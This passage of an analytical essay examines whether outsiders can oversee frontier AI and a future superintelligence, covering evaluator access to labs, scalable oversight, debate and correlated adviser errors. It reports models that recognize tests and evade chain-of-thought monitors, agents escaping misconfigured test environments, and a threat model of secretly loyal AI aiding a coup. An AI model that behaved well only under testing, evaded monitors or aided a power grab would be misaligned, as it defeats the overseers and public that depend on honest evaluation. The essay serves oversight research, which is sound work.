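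The AI Act also requires officials to protect the trade secrets and source code they see, so the public will have to take some of the Commission's conclusions on trust, just as members of Congress had to trust the Joint Committee. The important difference is that a company can challenge the Commission in court, where both sides have to give reasons and the judges normally publish theirs.

### METR's visits to OpenAI

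METR has no legal powers, but in 2026 it had more access to OpenAI than most outsiders. Its first task was to find out what had happened in the Hugging Face case. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit to its premises. That left important limits in the data, so the company invited them back twice to examine more data and run further experiments.

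The arrangement worked better than a fixed two-day visit would have, but only because OpenAI agreed to extend it. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have needed OpenAI's permission to see them.

In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, the system that tracks how the company's AI agents behave. METR's testers found the gaps during a review in which they had three weeks of deep access. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) describes the review as a pilot exercise.

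A week later, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes its current system as several layers of automated checks that pass serious cases to people. OpenAI now monitors every run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for doing well) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR had not evaluated the patches.

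A few outsiders with good access found problems in three weeks at OpenAI, a company full of specialists, and the company made changes. The public cannot find out whether those changes were sufficient unless OpenAI lets METR or someone else back in to check.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

On October 9, between METR's two reports, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

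The three give a different account. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job, and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

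Both accounts could be partly true. A company can reasonably invite an evaluator in and still forbid its staff to share certain facts, and a researcher can break such a rule while honestly trying to help. An outsider would need to see the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings to decide who was right. METR knows what Korbak told it but may not know what else OpenAI had against him.

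The dismissals may affect METR's work whichever side is right. Outside investigators often depend on insiders to tell them what to ask for, as Senator Anderson and the AEC's later critics did. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. If staff cannot tell what they are allowed to say, their safest course is to answer an evaluator's questions as narrowly as possible.

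OpenAI and an evaluator would both benefit from agreeing in writing, in advance, on which subjects are off limits and who decides in doubtful cases. A researcher who kept to the agreement would then have some protection. The dismissed researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

### Why companies limit access, and how testers reply

Companies have serious reasons to be careful about who can access their frontier models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run it without the company's safeguards, and each additional person with access is a possible source of a leak. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that was largely responsible. METR found that OpenAI had restricted even its own employees' access to the model, so the company was not singling out METR,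 at least in that case.

Trade secrets are a more awkward reason for secrecy, because they protect the company as well as the public. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and a rival could save much of that money by learning which methods worked. Governments recruit testers from AI companies, and a tester who came from one may later join another, which makes this worry more reasonable. But secrecy can also hide careless training or a skipped safety test, and an outsider cannot tell whether it does without seeing some of the secret information.

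Some findings are also dangerous. The British testers, for example, got one chatbot to give a recipe for making anthrax. They showed this to The New York Times, which agreed not to name the chatbot. Publishing the method could have helped a terrorist, but telling the company let it fix the problem. Such danger is a good reason to limit what testers publish, but not to stop them from testing.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that people who can only type questions into a model will miss faults they could find by examining its internal workings and the records of its training. Casper and his colleagues think companies can manage the risks of this deeper access with technical, physical and legal safeguards. For instance, a tester might sign a confidentiality agreement and work on the company's premises,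 without taking a copy of the model away.

METR staff went into OpenAI's offices and published what they found, which shows that on-site testing can work. It is slower and more expensive than sending the model to the tester, and the company controls the testing environment. It protects against theft much better than it protects trade secrets, because visitors will remember any training methods they learn about.

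### The same testers with and without access

The British institute's experience in the autumn of 2026 illustrates the difference between having the skill to check a model and having access to it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days.

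The institute presumably had much the same staff throughout those 17 days, so it lacked permission rather than skill, as Stuart Symington did before 1971. The episode also shows that the institute has little protection, since a foreign government could interrupt its work simply by asking.

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has drawn a similar conclusion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the work of 11 members of Parliament, identifies ten gaps in how the country oversees AI. Five concern what outsiders can find out: access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence before release, reports of incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten is a shortage of experts, although the committee warns that the government must keep bringing together people with the right skills.

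The MPs also want elected politicians to decide which risks society should accept, as Dahl and Weinberg did. They propose legal powers for the government because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will share a model, report an accident or act when public testers disagree with its assessment. An earlier British government had promised to give the institute a legal basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel a company to share anything.

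Lack of inside information is therefore the biggest barrier today, at least for bodies that already have good technical staff. Most of these bodies lack the standing to demand it, so they see only what a company or a government chooses to show them. The American center may be an exception, because with $10 million a year it might struggle to use full access even if it had it. More money for staff could help it as much as more documents.

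The EU will be a better test of how much expertise matters, because the Commission can now demand the documents and the models. If its officials and advisers still cannot tell whether a company's safety claims are true, they will need more expertise, which a stronger legal right to information will not replace.

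## Would oversight of a superintelligence be harder to enter or check?

Weber's parliament knew less about government than the officials it supervised, but those officials understood their own work. Nobody would understand a superintelligence that well, so its overseers would be dilettantes too. There would be one gap in knowledge between the public and the overseers, and another between the overseers and the system.

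Opening the files can narrow the gap between the public and the overseers, the kind of gap that kept Stuart Symington's colleagues from knowing how many warheads the country had. It does much less to narrow the gap between the overseers and the system, because the overseers already have the files and can't fully understand them. Those overseers would also have a motive to hide how little they understood, and official secrecy would make that easy.

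Both gaps already exist on a small scale. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Even readers of the unredacted report might therefore have been unable to judge the estimate.

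### Work that nobody can follow

Some AI output is already too long for anyone to read. Anthropic used AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous statement about whole numbers, in a form that a computer can check. The proof ran to 13 million lines, which would take about five months to read at one line a second, day and night. Even a willing expert from outside the company needed its equipment to check the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, recounts that when Anthropic asked him to look at it, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

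Most of those lines are probably routine, and human mathematicians had proved the theorem long before. A superintelligence might produce arguments whose main ideas were new to everyone, and no program could check most of those arguments.

Overseers' knowledge would also go out of date quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The Office of Technology Assessment needed about 18 months for a study. At that rate, the horizon would double five times in 18 months, so a study of models that could do day-long tasks would come out when models could do month-long ones.

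Some of those doublings are larger advances than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Still, the models studied at the start of a two-year course on overseeing AI would be well out of date by the time students graduated.

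METR also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Cost is part of the problem, because evaluators measure how hard a task is by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If each task took a person a year, this would take 100 years of work. For tasks that no human can do, there would be no human time to compare with.

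### Tests that the system recognizes

A track record is perhaps the best evidence Goldman's novice could have, but it would be useless if a superintelligence behaved well only when it thought someone was testing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that the earlier model was already very good at recognizing tests and sometimes did so without writing it down.

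Test results are much weaker evidence if the model can recognize the tests. If a model has a probability p of failing each test, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, evaluators can be fairly confident that the model fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if it recognized 900 of the tests and behaved well in those regardless of what it would have done otherwise, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to 3 percent. If it recognized all of them, its perfect record would be no evidence of what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it. The evaluators can't simply correct for this, because they don't know how many tests it recognized.

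OpenAI accepts the general point that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and in September it added a note to this effect to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A model recognizing that it is being tested does less harm when the test measures ability. A model that takes over a simulated company network has shown that it can, even if it recognized the test, but a model that fails might have failed on purpose. Overseers can therefore trust evidence that a superintelligence has a dangerous ability much more than evidence that it lacks one.

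### Insiders who control the tools

An outside tester usually examines whatever version of a model the company supplies. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, describes one such arrangement in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release.

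SecureBio tested several versions, including one that OpenAI never released and had stripped of its biological safeguards. In another, OpenAI had switched off the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, to see whether the model would refuse by itself. An early variant of this kind rarely refused requests to help evade screening, the checks meant to stop people from getting dangerous biological material. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. (The versions with all the usual safeguards had refused throughout.)

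Outsiders got this useful result in less than three weeks, but SecureBio could not have made those versions itself. If OpenAI had not offered one with the screening programs off, outsiders could not have seen the weakness. A superintelligence's overseers would depend even more on such tools, because they would be less likely to notice a fault by reading what the system wrote.

Companies and governments would also have better reasons for secrecy than they have now. Anthropic described its redactions of METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a superintelligence could design a new weapon or help a rival build another superintelligence, companies and governments might withhold most of what an outsider would want to see for the same reason.

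Secrecy of that kind has its own danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI powerful enough to help them seize control of a country. This might happen if one project got far ahead of its rivals, or if a few people within the leading project kept its best systems for themselves. In the past, people who tried to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. An AI workforce might do the work of those soldiers and officials without objecting. It might even be secretly loyal to one person, which overseers would find hard to detect.

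Shutting people out of an oversight body has different consequences if its members can use the technology they oversee. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew about the bombs but could not use them. A small committee that could give orders to a superintelligence might not need anyone else's help, and no junior employee would be in a position to tip off a senator.

The coup scenario is a forecast, and sharing the system more widely would create other risks, since every additional user might steal or misuse it. A legislature could reduce both kinds of risk by separating the right to inspect the system from the right to use it. For example, its minority party could be allowed to read a complete record of what the insiders asked the system to do, but not to give the system instructions. That would help only if nobody, including the system itself, could tamper with the record.

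### What the insiders would lose

Superintelligence might also make oversight less exclusive in one respect. A reactor engineer has a large advantage over a county commissioner because the engineer understands the reactor. If a superintelligence designed a reactor that neither of them could understand, the engineer's training would be worth less. The insiders' remaining advantage would then come mostly from having the files, the tools and more time with the system. Unlike an understanding of physics, these are things a law can require companies to share.

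Nobody can test this inference until a superintelligence exists, and it may well exaggerate how equal people would become. Someone who understands a tenth of a plan is much better placed than someone who understands none of it, and may know which part to worry about.

Two cases from November 2026 give the inference some support. Anthropic has a published threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it will meet when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic had said that it might meet the threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report on Anthropic, compared the public version with the company's definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra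 is a specialist, but the comparison needed only public documents. (METR's estimate of a doubling was rough: Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times.)

In the other case, a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's own time horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using code written almost entirely by AI. METR had treated the time people took on each task as exactly known, although some estimates came from only a few attempts. Allowing for this and similar problems changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The results could also be biased if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler's main obstacle was a lack of the data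 needed to test for this, which the blogger requested from METR.

### Proofs that outsiders can run

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Similarly, mathematicians write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, writes in *Lean* (2026) that people have to trust only a small part of the program, and that other programs can check the same proofs independently.

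Who wrote a proof matters less once software has checked it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no mathematician can check every result needed for new work, so most of them rely on people they know and journals they trust. If a stranger's proof has been checked, they can build on it. AI has made Lean, a program that checks proofs, much easier to use. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper.

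OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code. It soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

Someone still has to make sure the computer checked the right statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as properly written but never accept a proof of it. The more worrying mistake is a statement that is true and proved but doesn't mean what the reader thinks it means.

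Computers can now check proofs that no human could, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem of the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot this quickly, but some statements are very long. One company's AI proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry, and the definitions needed to understand the statement take up around 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

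Most questions about AI oversight are hard to state as claims that can be proved. To prove that a system will never deceive its operators, someone would have to define deception in terms of the billions of numbers inside the model and describe every situation it might meet. Proving that a risk is acceptable makes no sense, because that depends on what people are willing to accept.

Proofs may be more useful for the ordinary software around a superintelligence. De Moura reports that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote a widely used data-compression library in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Engineers might prove that the program confining an AI system never passes a message to the internet, and any regulator could then recheck the proof. The proof would still assume that the hardware worked and that staff had set up the network as described. AI agents have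 already escaped from misconfigured test environments.

AI has improved fastest at abilities that outsiders can test well, which is some comfort. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check whether an answer is right. But a superintelligence would, by definition, also be far ahead of people in nearly everything else.

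### Can weak judges supervise strong models?

For questions without proofs, researchers are looking for ways to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system, often with help from other AI systems. They call this scalable oversight.

Early results were encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered difficult questions. The participants did much better than either the assistant alone or people without help.

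Other researchers tried debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with two-choice questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. When weaker AI models judged instead, their accuracy rose from 48 percent, about what guessing would give, to 76 percent.

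The judges in that study could have understood the stories, so they mainly lacked information. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate still helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When both sides had the same information and the judge was simply less capable, the results were mixed. So debate seems better at making up for missing information than for missing skill, and a superintelligence's overseers would lack skill.

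People may also trust an AI system too readily. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was usually right but sometimes wrong. The methods tested gave no overall advantage. After doing research online, people became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. A reanalysis of earlier experiments with more hopeful results suggested that people had done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

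*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 11. AI models of different strengths played four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat an overseer: debate, a war game, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and Mafia, a party game about finding the liars in a group.

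They then calculated how well nested oversight would work. In this arrangement, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and supervises the next. At a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, the best nested arrangement succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate, 14 percent in Mafia, 10 percent in the search for hidden flaws and 9 percent in the war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. These results come from games, and real overseers might have other advantages, such as being able to switch the system off.

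A simplified version of the calculation shows when nesting helps. Suppose the overseers divide a gap of 400 points into n equal steps, and the overseer gets a bonus of b points at each step because catching a deception is easier than hiding it. The chance of success at one step is then 1/(1 + 10^((400/n − b)/400)), and every step has to succeed.

| Number of steps | Success with no bonus | Success with a bonus of 400 points |
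|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

More steps only add chances to fail when there is no bonus, but with a large bonus, two steps work better than one or four. The approach therefore depends on whether checking is easier than hiding, and judging by these games, that varies a great deal from task to task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) aims to make oversight more dependable while a system is in use. It combines rules that make an AI agent act cautiously with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a limit on how often a safeguard will fail. It offers formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in a row. Such guarantees generally require future cases to resemble past ones in some specified way, and a system that behaves differently during tests than in use could break that condition.

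AI models are also still fairly poor at some of the work an overseer does. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models may well improve at both, but an overseer relying on current models would get much better help with code than with judgment.

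### Advisers with the same blind spot

A citizens' group can already afford an AI adviser, even if it could never afford a physicist like Henry Kendall. Such advisers could greatly help outsiders question a superintelligence's overseers, but the best ones would probably belong to the companies under inspection. A group that used OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI would reveal its questions to the company and have to trust the model not to favour its maker.

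Open-weight models avoid part of this problem because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't watch users or cut them off. These models are not far behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago the best proprietary models had reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Writing for Epoch AI in October, Barry estimated a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

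If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an outsider's adviser that lags by 93 days can handle tasks a little over half as long as the insider's can. With a lag of six and a half months, it can handle tasks less than a third as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general lag at about 4.4 months and found that open models were improving faster. These comparisons exclude unreleased models that companies use internally, so the real gap between outsiders and insiders is larger. If AI research speeds up further, a three-month lag could matter much more than it does now.

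Outsiders might try to make up for weaker advisers by using several. Suppose a regulator asks three AI advisers to look for a serious flaw in a safety plan, and each misses such flaws 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a flaw only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

If half of each adviser's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, none of them will catch the 10 percent of flaws it covers. Each adviser misses one in nine of the remaining flaws, so all three miss another 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1 percent of all flaws. In total, about 10 percent of flaws get past all three advisers, more than 12 times as many as before.

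Adding another hundred advisers with the same blind spot would leave the figure at 10 percent. Adding one adviser whose mistakes were independent of the others' would reduce it to about 2 percent, even if that adviser also missed 20 percent of flaws. If the independent adviser missed half of all flaws, the figure would still fall to 5 percent.

Three advisers built on one model are therefore worth little more than one, even if they have different names and instructions. They are like the engineers in Goldman's argument who all trust the same colleague. Advisers built on different companies' models should be better, but perhaps not by much. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate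 models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

A regulator would do better to mix different kinds of adviser, such as a competitor's model, a proof-checking program and a human specialist who has worked on similar failures. The human might miss more flaws than any of the models and still be the most valuable addition, by catching flaws the models miss. The regulator could test each combination by hiding known flaws in old safety plans and counting those that all the advisers miss.

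### Would it be harder to get in?

Technical difficulty would probably be a weaker reason to keep outsiders off a body overseeing a superintelligence than it was with nuclear reactors. Weinberg wanted a permanent guard because its members would know how to run the plants. A body overseeing a superintelligence would still need specialists to secure the computers and run the tests, but they could not claim to understand the system itself. Many of the remaining decisions would be about how much risk to accept, and a judge or an accountant with good advisers might make those as well as a machine-learning researcher.

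Secrecy would be a stronger reason to keep outsiders off oversight bodies, because the information could be much more dangerous. Entry would probably become harder in practice, unless a law reserved seats for outsiders before the system existed. People who already had exclusive access to a superintelligence would have little need to agree to such a law.

A fairly simple experiment could change this view. Researchers could plant flaws in AI-written safety plans, then give groups of specialists and laypeople the same plans and advisers. If the specialists found far more of the flaws, and kept doing so as the AI systems got stronger, there would be a good case for reserving most seats for them. That case would weaken if the difference shrank. The argument from secrecy would also weaken if inspectors could do their work without learning anything that would help someone copy the system.

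### Would it be harder to check?

Checking would become easier for claims that people can state exactly, such as that a proof is valid or that software does what its designers specified. Checking claims about how a superintelligence would behave in a new situation, which matter more, would probably become much harder. Outsiders would still need better access to find out which tests the overseers had run, but the overseers themselves might not know what the results meant.

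Experiments would give the best reason for more hope if weaker overseers caught deliberately deceptive models about as often when the gap in ability was large as when it was small, on realistic work as well as in games. Outsiders might then be able to rely on the same methods. It would also help if researchers could show that a model had not recognized a test, perhaps by examining its internal workings. But if models kept getting better at noticing tests, or advisers from different companies increasingly made the same mistakes, even full access to the files would not be enough to check a superintelligence.
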